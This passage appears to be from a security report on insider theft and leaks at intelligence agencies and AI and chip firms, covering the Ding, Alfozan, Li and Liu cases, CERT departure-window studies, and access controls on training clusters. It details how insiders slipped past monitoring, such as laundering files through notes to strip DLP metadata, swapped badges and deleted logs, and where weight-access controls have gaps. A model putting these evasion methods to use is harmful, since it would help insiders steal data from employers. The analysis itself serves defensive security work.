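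What first drew attention to him is less certain. ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances, says that his employer detected the activity and that this led to the FBI's involvement. But the October article quoted a Top Secret report word for word, so officials could instead have found him by checking who had printed the report. In that case, the monitoring was still valuable, but for identifying a suspect after a leak. Johnson wrote that the affidavit was meant only to show probable cause and left out some of what he knew.

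Even if the employer did raise the alarm, four articles containing classified information appeared before the arrest, and a fifth came out the day after. Detection may have taken less than ten weeks, because investigators sometimes let a suspect continue while they collect evidence. The date of the first alert is not public.

### Why the safeguards failed

These cases involve five kinds of failure. More monitoring software would mainly help with one of them, which is having no monitoring on a system at all, as happened with DevLAN. The CIA task force wrote that, for most of the data on its other mission systems, the agency would have been just as unaware of a theft. To avoid this, an organization has to know which systems its teams run for themselves. A research group that sets up its own servers to move faster can recreate the problem without breaking any rule.

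When nobody acts on an alert, the remedy is instead to make a named person responsible for responding. This applies to the inaction in Teixeira's unit and to the warning signs that the CIA failed to put together. These warnings came at least partly from people. It is not clear from the public accounts whether monitoring software also produced alerts about either man.

Misuse is harder to detect when it resembles someone's normal duties, because monitoring depends on a contrast between what a person does and what the job requires. An IT support specialist reading about Russian troop movements is clearly outside his job, if anyone checks, but a developer opening source code on a development network looks normal, at least until he copies an unusual amount of it. The CIA made this problem worse by leaving its tools open to most of the people on the network, so that opening them did not look suspicious.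 Narrower access limits what an insider can take and makes attempts to go further easier to notice. But AI researchers often have good reasons to read outside their own project, so a laboratory that narrowed access would lose some collaboration.

Administrators and other technical staff pose a separate problem for monitoring. They often have wide access because they keep systems running, and they may know what the logs record. If they also control the logs, they can remove the evidence. Shared passwords like those on DevLAN add to the problem. Schulte was a software engineer, Teixeira worked in IT support, and Perez-Lugones was a system administrator, but three cases are far too few to show that technical staff leak more often than others.

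Some copying leaves no digital trace. Perez-Lugones' alleged notes and the photographs Teixeira took at home are examples. Screen capture would help an investigator who already suspected somebody, but it cannot distinguish someone reading a page slowly from someone writing it down. Searching bags or banning notepads might help in a secure facility, but would be much harder to impose on engineers who work partly from home.

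The categories overlap in Teixeira's case. Logs recorded his conduct at first, but part of it later moved to where they could not record it, and the people around him did not stop it. Fixing any one of these problems might have shortened the leak, but it is impossible to say by how much.

### The cases that never come to light

All three men's material became public, through WikiLeaks, Discord and a newspaper. An agency can learn of a leak from its publication, whether or not it monitors its staff. Someone who sells documents to a foreign government or takes them to a competitor has good reason to keep quiet, and so does the recipient. The CIA task force said that if a hostile state had received the Vault 7 data and not published it, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss".

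Known cases are not a representative sample of insider thefts, because the way a theft unfolds affects whether anyone learns about it. This selection bias matters for AI laboratories because they worry most about thefts by rivals and foreign governments, which are the least likely to come to light on their own.

The record also leaves out monitoring's successes. Deterred thefts leave no trace, and cases caught early may never reach court because agencies handle lesser matters through security or personnel offices. When a case does reach court, prosecutors have little reason to disclose the trigger that led to the suspect.

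At a hypothetical agency, 40 employees consider stealing secrets over ten years. Monitoring deters 20 of them and catches another five early, whom the agency deals with privately. Ten sell documents undetected, and five publish what they took. The public sees only the five leaks that monitoring failed to stop, although it prevented 25 of the 40 potential thefts.

At a second agency, only five employees ever consider leaking. Monitoring deters and catches none of them, and all five publish. The public record is the same as at the first agency, so a list of famous leaks can show how monitoring fails but not how often it succeeds. An organization could learn more from staged thefts, in which trusted employees copy marked files on instruction, because it would know how many attempts there had been.

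## How were insiders at AI and chip companies found out?

Prosecutors have brought criminal cases against former engineers at Google and OpenAI, and monitoring software did not expose the main conduct in either case. Google learned how much Linwei Ding had copied only after an outsider told its security team about a talk he had given in Beijing, about 19 months after his first upload. Google's monitoring had caught a smaller upload by Ding about three weeks before the tip, but the investigator closed that case. OpenAI's security staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television, and prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan planted it. Once investigators had a name or an object to start from, they learned a good deal from logs within days.

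A jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets, and he is appealing. No court has ruled on whether Alfozan is guilty, so the account of his conduct comes largely from prosecutors.

### How Ding got files past Google's monitoring

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about Google's chips, including its AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU).

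According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google already logged uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox and ran a data loss prevention (DLP) system. It also combined badge scans, login addresses and two-factor authentication records in a database that automated tools and analysts checked for signs of misuse. The indictment may overstate these safeguards, since information only counts as a trade secret if its owner took reasonable steps to protect it, and prosecutors needed to show that Google had.

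Ding uploaded files at intervals from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023. He copied text and screenshots from Google's intranet into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs, and uploaded the PDFs to a personal account. The Wire China, a news magazine that covered the trial, reported that he uploaded 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 within about three months.

Matt Linton, of Google's security team, testified that copying this way removed details that the company's WebProtect software relied on, such as who wrote a document and which internal folder it came from. Each PDF therefore looked like a new file that Ding had made himself. File shadowing might also have failed to connect the PDFs to the original documents. Screen captures would have shown the source page, but someone would have needed a reason to review them.

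Many of the files had names that matched Google's internal codenames for its most advanced AI chips, so a simpler rule that flagged those names in transfers to personal accounts might have worked better. Engineers who work on those chips presumably use the codenames all day, but they have much less reason to send files named after them to a personal account.

Google's security officials also pointed to the volume of data. A logging system called Santa captures about 3 trillion data points on employees' activity per day, and the software that tracks uploads and downloads records six million events a day. If each of Ding's first 129 files counted as one event, they made up about one in 46,500 of an average day's events. That volume explains why nobody found the files by chance, but it is a weaker excuse for lacking a working trigger, because software can easily filter six million events a day.

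### The alert that Google closed

On about December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Some of the files had information about Google employees, and the security team worried that he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. It is not clear why monitoring caught this upload and missed the earlier ones. He may have sent these files without passing them through Notes first.

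Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned Ding by video at 9 a.m. Pacific time on December 8. Ding was in China, where it was 1 a.m. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that he had the impression Ding was not in the office. Ding said that the files were evidence of his work at Google and that he had no plans to leave. He then signed a "self-deletion affidavit" stating that he had destroyed every copy of Google's non-public information in his possession, and Fuller closed the case.

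Google's badge and login records both contradicted Ding's story. Another employee had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on December 4, 6 and 8, making him appear to be at work in California on the day Fuller interviewed him, but his laptop's internet address placed him in China. According to the indictment, Google's system was designed to produce an "Impossible Location Signal" when badge and login locations conflicted, but The Wire China reports that the company failed to flag the discrepancy.

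The employee who swiped Ding's badge, his former intern, told the court that he had not mentioned a startup to her. She also said it was not uncommon for staff to swipe badges for one another after Google introduced a return-to-office policy in 2023. If she was right, checking badge swipes against employees' locations may have produced many alerts about people who were merely at home. But Ding was already under suspicion, so Fuller had reason to ask why his badge was used in California while he was in China.

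When Google searched Ding's network activity at the end of December, it found his uploads from 2022 and 2023 almost at once. The records of those uploads presumably existed on December 8 too, so Google would probably have exposed him then if it had searched back 19 months instead of dealing only with the 66 files.

Google closed the case before Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential*, a Department of Justice press release about the verdict, states that he did this less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, so the download came after he had signed the affidavit. Google could not have seen it on his work laptop, because he was moving files from one personal storage location to another.

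### The tip, and what the logs added

Ding had been running Zhisuan, a company in China that aimed to build computing systems for training large AI models. On November 24, 2023, he pitched it to investors at an event held by MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup incubator. On one slide, he claimed experience with Google's computing platform and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it". The next day, MiraclePlus published a write-up that named Ding and mentioned Google. For the next month, anyone at Google who searched for him in Chinese could probably have found it.

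Two days after Ding resigned, Google's logs recorded him trying to open many internal documents, including some he had no permission to view. These attempts did not trigger an alert either. Late that night, someone outside the company, whose identity is not public, told Google about the Beijing presentation, and the security team suspended his network access within about an hour.

But his laptop still worked. The next morning he entered the campus with a guest badge, tried repeatedly to log in, then deleted thousands of the PDFs and emptied the trash folder. Google locked the laptop half an hour later. The deletion achieved little, because Google had the activity logs and the uploaded copies were still in his personal account. The FBI searched his home on January 6, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket, and searched the account on January 13.

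Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Google's work on this insider threat was "horrific". The criticism seems fair of the detection and the December interview, but Google reconstructed Ding's uploads well. That reconstruction depended on how long Google kept its logs. If it had deleted them after 12 months, it would have lost its own record of the nearly 600 files Ding uploaded in the first three months.

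### From 105 documents to 14,000 pages

News reports put the size of the theft anywhere from 105 to 14,000, mainly because they count different things.

- The 105 documents are those that prosecutors said contained trade secrets.
- The "more than 1,000" are unique files of confidential information, according to the superseding indictment. The Wire China gives a figure of over 1,200 documents.
- The "more than two thousand" are pages that contained alleged trade secrets. The exact count at trial was 2,425.
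- The 14,000 are all the pages he uploaded, including 4,374 screenshots.

Fox Business' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* lists three of these counts together. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) refers to 14,000 "files", which almost certainly should be pages. Some later articles still use "more than 500" files, the count in the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024). Prosecutors roughly doubled that count 11 months later without explaining why, though they had probably examined more of the account by then.

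About one in six of the uploaded pages contained an alleged secret, so an analyst who checked a handful could easily have seen only harmless notes.

### Ding's defence, sentence and appeal

Ding's lawyers told the jury that he took notes to remember his work and that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. They said Google's patents already disclosed much of the technology, and that the company had labelled even a cartoon "Confidential". They also argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). According to the indictment, however, only staff whose jobs related to the trade secrets could access them.

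If the defence's figure is right, it also helps explain why monitoring worked poorly. Such wide access would have made opening the files look normal, as it did on the CIA's development network, so only the upload would have looked suspicious.

Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the files to anyone, but the jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He let the trade-secret convictions stand.

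On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for the offence. Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit, relying on the broadcaster KQED, puts the fine at $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts it at $2,500. By October 19 Ding was appealing, and the State Department had sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

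### The recorder at OpenAI

Ding's uploads left traces that Google could have read earlier. The device in the Alfozan case was much harder to find by monitoring computers. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television. Executives used the room for meetings and to brief government officials. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a Financial Times report, says they found it during a routine check.

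Prosecutors believe Alfozan installed the recorder around September 28. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office was in contact with* reports that they allege he had modified it so that no data could pass between it and the television, and had encrypted its memory card. A tool that monitors laptops would not have detected the recorder. A scan for unknown wireless devices might have, if the recorder was transmitting, which is uncertain.

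The search continued after the first recorder was found. The room had no camera in late September, though other cameras in the building filmed Alfozan nearby around that time. A camera was running in the room by early October, and on October 5 it allegedly recorded him checking behind the television. That same day, according to RMF24's *Podsłuch w sercu OpenAI. Urządzenie ukryto za telewizorem*, a Polish report based on the BBC's, security staff found a bag elsewhere in the building containing his wallet, his documents and a second, similar recorder.

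Logs then helped explain what the staff had found. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* describes a complaint in which prosecutors allege that Alfozan asked an internal productivity tool where the company's leaders met and where they hosted outside partners. According to the Financial Times report, the tool was Codex, an OpenAI product, and he also asked it about meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. One set of questions was about ministry officials' September 9 visit, three weeks before staff found the recorder.

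Queries like these are a fairly new kind of evidence. File access logs show what someone opened but leave an analyst to guess why. A question typed to an AI tool often reveals what the person wants to know. OpenAI could in theory have set up an alert for questions about executives' meeting rooms, but their assistants and anyone invited to a meeting have good reasons to ask them too. The questions look much more suspicious when considered alongside the hidden microphone than they would have on September 9.

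Investigators also found that a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife contained questions about recording speech, encrypting a memory card and listening remotely. The complaint does not name the chatbot. Most employers have no access to the private accounts of employees' families, so workplace monitoring would usually miss this evidence. OpenAI said it used its own AI to identify the employee who planted the recorder, but it has not published enough detail to show how much this depended on the logs.

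### What the FBI found in November

Investigators learned the scale of the alleged recording only after they examined Alfozan's devices. Prosecutors said in November that his personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that the computer held AI-generated transcripts, that some recordings were on Dropbox, and that his phone contained images of a confidential partnership document.

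Prosecutors say the recordings total more than 160 hours. If the recorder behind the television was there for only two days, it could not have captured all of this audio, and OpenAI recovered no files from its memory card. Most of the audio must have come from other recorders or earlier visits to the room. CBS News reports that his phone had photographs of at least one other concealed recorder. The routine check therefore found one device quickly, but probably several weeks after the recording began.

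Alfozan was indicted on October 27 for intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He is not charged with espionage or trade-secret theft, so the case is much narrower than the publicity suggests. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers deny that he has covert ties to the Saudi government and have described him as a tinkerer who was too curious.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse denied bail on October 19, then on November 24 ordered his release on a $1 million bond with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew. Tse said the case as it stood involved "no spy story", according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The previous week, prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government. At the hearing, however, they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices,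 as The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* also reports. Possessing such material does not by itself mean he stole it, and he could still face further charges. The trial is set for January 20, 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

### Who or what raised the alarm

Ding's uploads count as two episodes for this comparison, because Google discovered them in different ways.

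| Episode | First alarm | Delay | Damage already done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ding's uploads, May 2022 to May 2023 | A tip from outside Google | About 19 months from the first upload | More than 1,000 files in a personal account, and trade secrets on his own computer |
| Ding's upload, December 2023 | Google's monitoring | Six days at most | 66 files in a second personal account |
| Alfozan's alleged recordings, September 2026 | A physical check of a room | About two days for the recorder found, but probably weeks for the recording as a whole | Dozens of recorded meetings and conversations |

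Early detection worked once, when Google noticed the 66 files within a week. But an alert is of little use if the person who responds to it looks only at the event that triggered it. Google's follow-up was weak because the company relied on Ding's word that he had deleted everything.

These discoveries came too late to limit the damage much. Google cut off Ding's access after the files had left the company, and OpenAI found the recorder after its executives had allegedly been recorded for weeks. Removing the device may have protected later meetings in that room. The FBI's search the day before Ding's flight probably did more to contain that case than Google's software did, although nobody can rule out that he had made other copies.

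Deterrence failed with Ding. His badge arrangement suggests that he expected Google to check where he was, and that this changed how he acted more than what he planned to do. If the allegations are true, Alfozan encrypted his recordings but still asked his employer's AI tool incriminating questions.

The companies succeeded most clearly at working out who had done what once they had a lead. Google traced a year of uploads within days of the tip. OpenAI had a suspect on camera five days after finding the recorder, and the FBI arrested him four days later. But OpenAI could not tell from its logs how many meetings he had allegedly recorded, because the audio was on his own computer.

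### No public case of stolen frontier weights

Neither man is accused of taking model weights. The secrets in Ding's case concerned the chips, networking and software that Google uses to train models. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. Its statement did not cover recorded conversations or confidential partnership plans.

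No public case, criminal or civil, appears to involve an insider stealing the weights of a frontier model. Perhaps the limits on access and outgoing traffic work, or thieves prefer design documents, which are smaller and easier to explain away. Such a theft may also have happened without the company disclosing it or even knowing about it. Google, for example, would have known about only 66 of Ding's files if he had not appeared on stage in Beijing.

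## Why does theft cluster around an employee's departure?

People moving to a new job have a reason to take files, and they have to do it before their last day at the old one. Some also feel that the work is theirs. In a set of 48 US cases from more than a decade ago, over half of the people who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. The true share may be lower, because employers probably look hardest at people who have just left. Even so, employers don't have time to read everyone's logs, and the departure window (the weeks before and after an employee gives notice or leaves) is a sensible period to focus on.

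### What the CERT studies measured

The 48 cases come from the CERT program at Carnegie Mellon University, which has collected reports of insider crimes since 2001. *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) examined 50 thefts, chosen from 64 because they were likely to have left traces on a computer or network. Insiders took trade secrets, such as product designs and formulas, in 52% of the cases. They took internal business information, such as price lists, in 30% and source code in 20%. Engineers and scientists made up 44% of the thieves.

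The methods these insiders used are now dated. Work email and removable media each featured in 30% of cases, and only three of the 50 insiders sent files out through channels such as websites or file-transfer servers. Ding uploaded files to a personal cloud account. A laboratory that based its monitoring triggers on the 2011 list could watch its USB ports and miss uploads like his.

*Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) examines how far back an employer should look when somebody leaves. The analysis required the exact date of each person's last theft, and only 26 of the 93 thefts then in the database qualified. In all 26, the insider stole before leaving and the employer found out afterwards. The sample excludes people caught while still employed and people who stole and stayed, so it can show when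 departing insiders steal, but not what share of all theft they commit.

The researchers fitted a curve to the 26 cases. On this curve, the chance that the last theft happened within *d* days of departure is 1 − 0.9795^*d*. A review of the final 21 days would cover about 35% of last thefts, 30 days 46%, 60 days 71% and 130 days 93%.

The curve fitted so badly that a standard test rejected it (p = 0.017), but the researchers used it anyway because they had so few cases. They then drew 1,000 simulated data sets from it. These cannot add information about real thefts, though the researchers argue that they produce a longer and more cautious window than the raw dates would. Sixty days seems a reasonable starting guess, but it doesn't measure how many thefts a review would detect, because somebody still has to recognize the theft in the logs. Moore and colleagues knew of no organization that had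 tried this kind of review.

The curve also shows only each person's last theft, so someone who had copied files for years appears in the final week if they took one more file then. Ding's last upload would put him inside the 60-day window, although he took most of his files much earlier.

Other CERT publications repeat the 30-day finding, but they draw on the same growing database, so they don't confirm it independently. The database also includes only cases that became public. In a 2010 survey that Hanley and colleagues cite, respondents said organizations had handled 72% of insider incidents internally, without legal action.

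Two companies that sell monitoring software focus on different periods before an employee leaves. Veriato calls the 30 days before notice the high-risk period, while CurrentWare's *How to Keep Data Safe When Offboarding Employees* urges particularly strict monitoring in the 90 days before departure. Both companies profit if employers watch departing employees more closely. The periods also end on different dates, the first at notice and the second at departure. If an employee gives two weeks' notice, only 16 of the 30 days before her last day come before she gave notice.

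### Why people take files as they leave

Most insiders who stole intellectual property wanted it for a new job, for a business of their own, or to take to a foreign government or organization, according to a chapter of *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* reprinted by InformIT. Very few stole it to sell, though CERT's researchers had expected money to be the motive. An engineer can open a design document at work whenever she likes, so she has little use for a private copy until she is about to join a rival and lose access.

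Departure can also turn a careless habit into theft. An engineer may have kept work files on her home computer for months because it was convenient. When she leaves, she has to decide whether to delete them.

Confusion about ownership was common in the cases that involved source code. Insiders often told investigators or courts that they could take the code because they had written it. In one case, two contract developers claimed that they owned programs they had written for a client and demanded that the client stop using them. They downloaded the code through remote access that the client had forgotten to close when their contracts ended. An AI researcher who invented a training method may well feel that they own it too. A clear agreement about ownership and a timely reminder of it might prevent some of these thefts without any recording of user activity.

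Neither would do much about someone who plans the theft in advance. CERT's cases divide about equally between "entitled independents", who act mostly alone, and "ambitious leaders", who recruit others to steal for some larger purpose. People with a larger purpose presumably start earlier, which can make them harder to detect. An employee who copies everything in her last week produces a burst of activity that is unusual for her and falls inside any review window. If she instead copies two documents a week for a year, each week looks normal, and the employer may have deleted the oldest logs by the time she resigns.

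One insider in the CERT collection had an offer from a competitor three months before he resigned and lied to colleagues about it. Days before leaving, he persuaded a coworker to copy his files to an external drive, supposedly to free up disk space, and came in at odd hours to burn more files onto a CD. A 30-day review would have caught the copying but missed the previous two months, when he already had a motive.

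### Xuechen Li, whose employer found the copying too late

Xuechen Li joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped train its Grok model. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of copying confidential files to personal storage shortly before he left. The dates below are from xAI's account.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 25 | Li copies files from his work laptop to personal storage |
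| July 28 | He resigns, having already accepted a job at OpenAI |
| August 1 | On his last day, he signs a statement that he has returned all company material |
| August 11 | xAI finds the copying in a routine review of security logs |

xAI had software designed to detect and prevent such transfers. The software recorded this one but evidently didn't block it, and 17 days passed before anyone noticed. If xAI had reviewed Li's recent activity on the day he resigned, it would have had four days to question him while he still worked there. xAI says that he deleted system logs, and renamed and compressed the files before uploading them. The security software's own records survived, presumably because they were stored somewhere he could not reach.

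xAI also says that the signed statement led it to let Li go without further investigation. Google had relied on a similar statement from Ding. The delay then made recovery harder. According to xAI, Li changed the password to the most important storage account on the day he received its demand letter, and his lawyer later said that he did not remember the new one.

xAI says Li admitted, in writing and with his lawyer present, that he took the files and tried to hide it. In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its secrets, according to CCN's *Elon Musk*. Such an order keeps things as they are while a case proceeds and doesn't decide whether he stole anything.

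xAI sued OpenAI separately. It later alleged that Li had uploaded all of Grok's source code to his personal iCloud and GitHub accounts and opened those accounts from OpenAI's network, as Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* describes. Lin had dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI did not point to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She dismissed it again in June without letting xAI amend its claims, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. Those rulings concern OpenAI's conduct and leave the claims against Li undecided.

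### Chang Liu, whose access outlasted his job

Chang Liu, an electrical engineer, left Apple for OpenAI on January 22, 2026. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) accuses him of keeping a work laptop and not responding to messages about his exit interview and the return of his devices. Apple alleges that he discovered around February 9 that he could still open its network storage, and that he downloaded dozens of confidential files over several weeks while developing hardware for OpenAI.

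Apple says it normally disables this access when people leave, and blames a previously unknown authentication bug. It found the bug while investigating internal messages, according to Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026).

OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Its *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) argues that Apple often fails to close access when people leave, so former employees still have files they don't want or even know about. OpenAI also published messages in which Apple staff ask Liu for help after he left. On January 23, a colleague was still copying files from Liu's account and planned to finish before clicking "the sad button in workday", apparently the step that records a departure in Apple's personnel software. In March, someone who had been added to a similar conversation called it "highly irregular" and asked to be removed.

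The messages support OpenAI's claim that colleagues sought Liu's help, but none contains a request for him to download files from Apple's network storage. Both companies could be partly right. A bug may have left his access open, and his old team's habit of consulting him may have made using it seem less serious.

Apple and OpenAI met in court on October 14. Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple on an injunction, and OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. OpenAI must also collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices.

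Hours before the hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation, saying that an employee who had come from Apple and later returned had sent more than 100 highly confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts. Apple replied that it has policies against using former employers' confidential information. If OpenAI's claim is true, an AI laboratory that recruits heavily from rivals faces the same problem when its own employees leave.

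### A departure procedure

CERT's advice and these two cases suggest the following order when someone resigns.

1. **Notice date.** The personnel department records the date and tells the security team the same day. Hanley and Montelibano (2011), in *Insider Threat Control*, warn that personnel systems don't always tell security staff who is leaving. They suggest using the date on which an account is due to expire as a substitute.
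2. **Review of earlier activity.** Security staff look back at least 60 days, and further for people who could reach the most valuable material. They ask whoever is responsible for the data whether a transfer had a work purpose. The employer must have kept the logs, and in Europe the law limits how far such a review may go.
3. **Narrower access.** The leaver keeps only what she needs for the handover. Her team moves the files it needs to a shared folder, so that nobody has to use her account or call her in March.
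4. **Return of devices.** Someone checks each device against an inventory. Asking the leaver whether she has returned everything would not reveal a second laptop.
5. **Exit interview.** This comes after the review, so that the interviewer can ask about particular transfers. It is also a chance to explain who owns the code and to ask for files back. A signed statement may help in court later, but it doesn't show that she deleted anything.
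6. **Account check.** An administrator tries to use each of her old accounts, including remote access, cloud storage, code repositories and access keys. He repeats the test a few weeks later, since Liu allegedly found his way in 18 days after leaving.

An alert for any activity on a former employee's account would take little effort to add to the last step. If OpenAI is right that former Apple staff often have access they don't know about, automatic syncing might set off some of these alerts. Even those alerts would show the employer which accounts it had forgotten to close.

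Hanley and Montelibano turned part of the review into a simple search for emails over 50,000 bytes that a departing employee sent outside the organization in the previous 30 days. They advise against running such rules on all staff because of the number of false alarms, which is the main argument for concentrating on departing employees. But the search would miss a few pages of plain text, and it doesn't cover personal webmail or cloud storage.

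The steps should come in a different order for a dismissal, because the employer knows the date before the employee does. Security staff can finish their review in advance and close the accounts while the manager is delivering the news. An angry administrator who keeps access for even ten minutes could delete data as well as copy it. The 60-day window may be less useful for dismissals, as Moore and colleagues suspect, perhaps because people who don't expect to leave have less reason to collect files beforehand.

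### Employees who hide their plans

The procedure starts when the employer learns that someone is leaving, but a careful thief will have finished copying files by then. According to xAI, Li copied the files three days before he resigned. A review on the notice date could have revealed the copying sooner, but only blocking the transfer would have kept the files inside the company.

Some employees also hide their plans to leave so they can keep their access. Apple alleges that Tang Tan, its former design executive and now OpenAI's hardware chief, told recruits not to reveal their new jobs so they could stay at Apple as long as possible. It also says he and his colleagues gave them an internal document describing Apple's security procedures for departures. OpenAI says Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. In a separate suit, Apple accuses a former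 engineer, Di Liu, of concealing a job offer from Snap to keep his access, according to Particle.news' *Apple Sues Ex-Engineer Over Theft of Vision Pro Trade Secrets*.

Employers have only weak signs of who is about to leave. xAI points out that Li had just sold about $7 million of his shares, but many people at AI companies sell shares when they get the chance, so a trigger based on sales would mostly flag staff who weren't planning to leave. Blocking or flagging all large transfers to personal accounts seems more useful because it doesn't depend on knowing anyone's plans.

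Monitoring departing employees also does little to stop friends who still work at the company from passing them information. Apple alleges that for months after Liu left, a colleague who still worked there sent him updates on confidential projects, and that he coached her on how to copy files without "trouble with the security team". She joined OpenAI in April. A procedure for departing employees would not have covered her until she gave notice.

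## How are engineers' sessions on training clusters controlled and recorded?

A laboratory can give an engineer privileged access to a training cluster for a single repair, withdraw it a few hours later and keep a recording of the session. Privileged access management (PAM) software grants and withdraws the access, and some PAM products also make the recording. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that access to model weights needs approval from at least one other person and expires automatically. Neither company mentions recording engineers' sessions in its published descriptions.

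Monitoring software on staff laptops covers only part of this work. It can capture what an engineer types and sees, but the programs she starts run on other machines and may keep running after she closes the laptop.

### One repair, from request to review

When a machine failure stops a training run, the on-call engineer may have to find the faulty machine, remove it from the run and restart training from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. Even a routine repair can therefore involve the laboratory's most valuable files.

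The procedure described here is illustrative and is not any one company's. It combines what the laboratories have published with *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The engineer first signs in to her own account with a physical security key, a small device that helps prove she is present. Her everyday account lets her see that the run has stopped but not log in to its machines. A shared administrator account, like those on the CIA's DevLAN network, would undo this step.

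She then requests access to the machines in this run and explains why she needs it. Under this arrangement, called just-in-time access, she has access only for the duration of a particular task, so someone who steals her credentials between tasks gains little. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, a service the company built to handle such requests. It uses GPT-4 to suggest a specific role in place of a broad one, and people check the suggestions.

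Under two-person approval, anyone who wants to take certain steps, however senior, needs a colleague to read and approve the request. In a May 2025 report on its "ASL-3" security standard, Anthropic said that any employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical key, give a justification and get authorization from a second party at the time of the request. OpenAI requires approval from several parties for access to research storage that holds weights.

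NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make it harder for two people to collude. Rotation does not help if approvers accept every request without reading it. Under the NIST control, the second person approves particular commands or actions, while the laboratories describe approval for access. A colleague who approves access for a repair therefore has no say in whether the engineer then copies the checkpoint. A laboratory could close this gap by requiring separate approval to move weights out of the cluster.

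The system now issues a temporary credential, perhaps a digital certificate that works for two hours. The engineer presents it at a gateway, a server that every remote login must pass through. The gateway checks the certificate, connects her to the machines and starts recording the session. She removes the faulty machine and restarts the run.

The certificate expires after two hours. This prevents a new login but doesn't necessarily end an open session, so the gateway needs a separate rule to disconnect the engineer. The next day, someone compares what she did with what she had asked to do. The reviewer should not be the person who runs the access system, since SP 800-53 calls for separate staff to administer access and audit.

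Anthropic's 2025 standard covered theft of model weights by "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, a term that included anyone who could request temporary access. An on-call engineer would count as sophisticated because of her permissions, regardless of her skill. Two-party control still makes theft harder for her, but Anthropic did not claim this was enough to prevent it.

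Both companies also make exceptions. OpenAI wrote that research sometimes requires them and that other controls compensate. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. Outsiders cannot tell how common these exceptions are, so they cannot easily judge how closely daily practice matches the published design.

### Emergency access

If no approver is available, the engineer may need emergency access, which bypasses normal approval when waiting would do more harm. SP 800-53 calls this an "audited override" and leaves each organization to define who may use it and when. NIST's examples are threats to human life or to an organization's ability to do critical work.

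A stopped training run is expensive, though it doesn't threaten anyone's life. If a hypothetical cluster has 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, a six-hour wait for an approver wastes $120,000, so engineers would be under pressure to call almost any failure an emergency. Paying a second person to be on call overnight would cost far less, and would leave the emergency override for cases where both people are unreachable or the approval system itself has failed.

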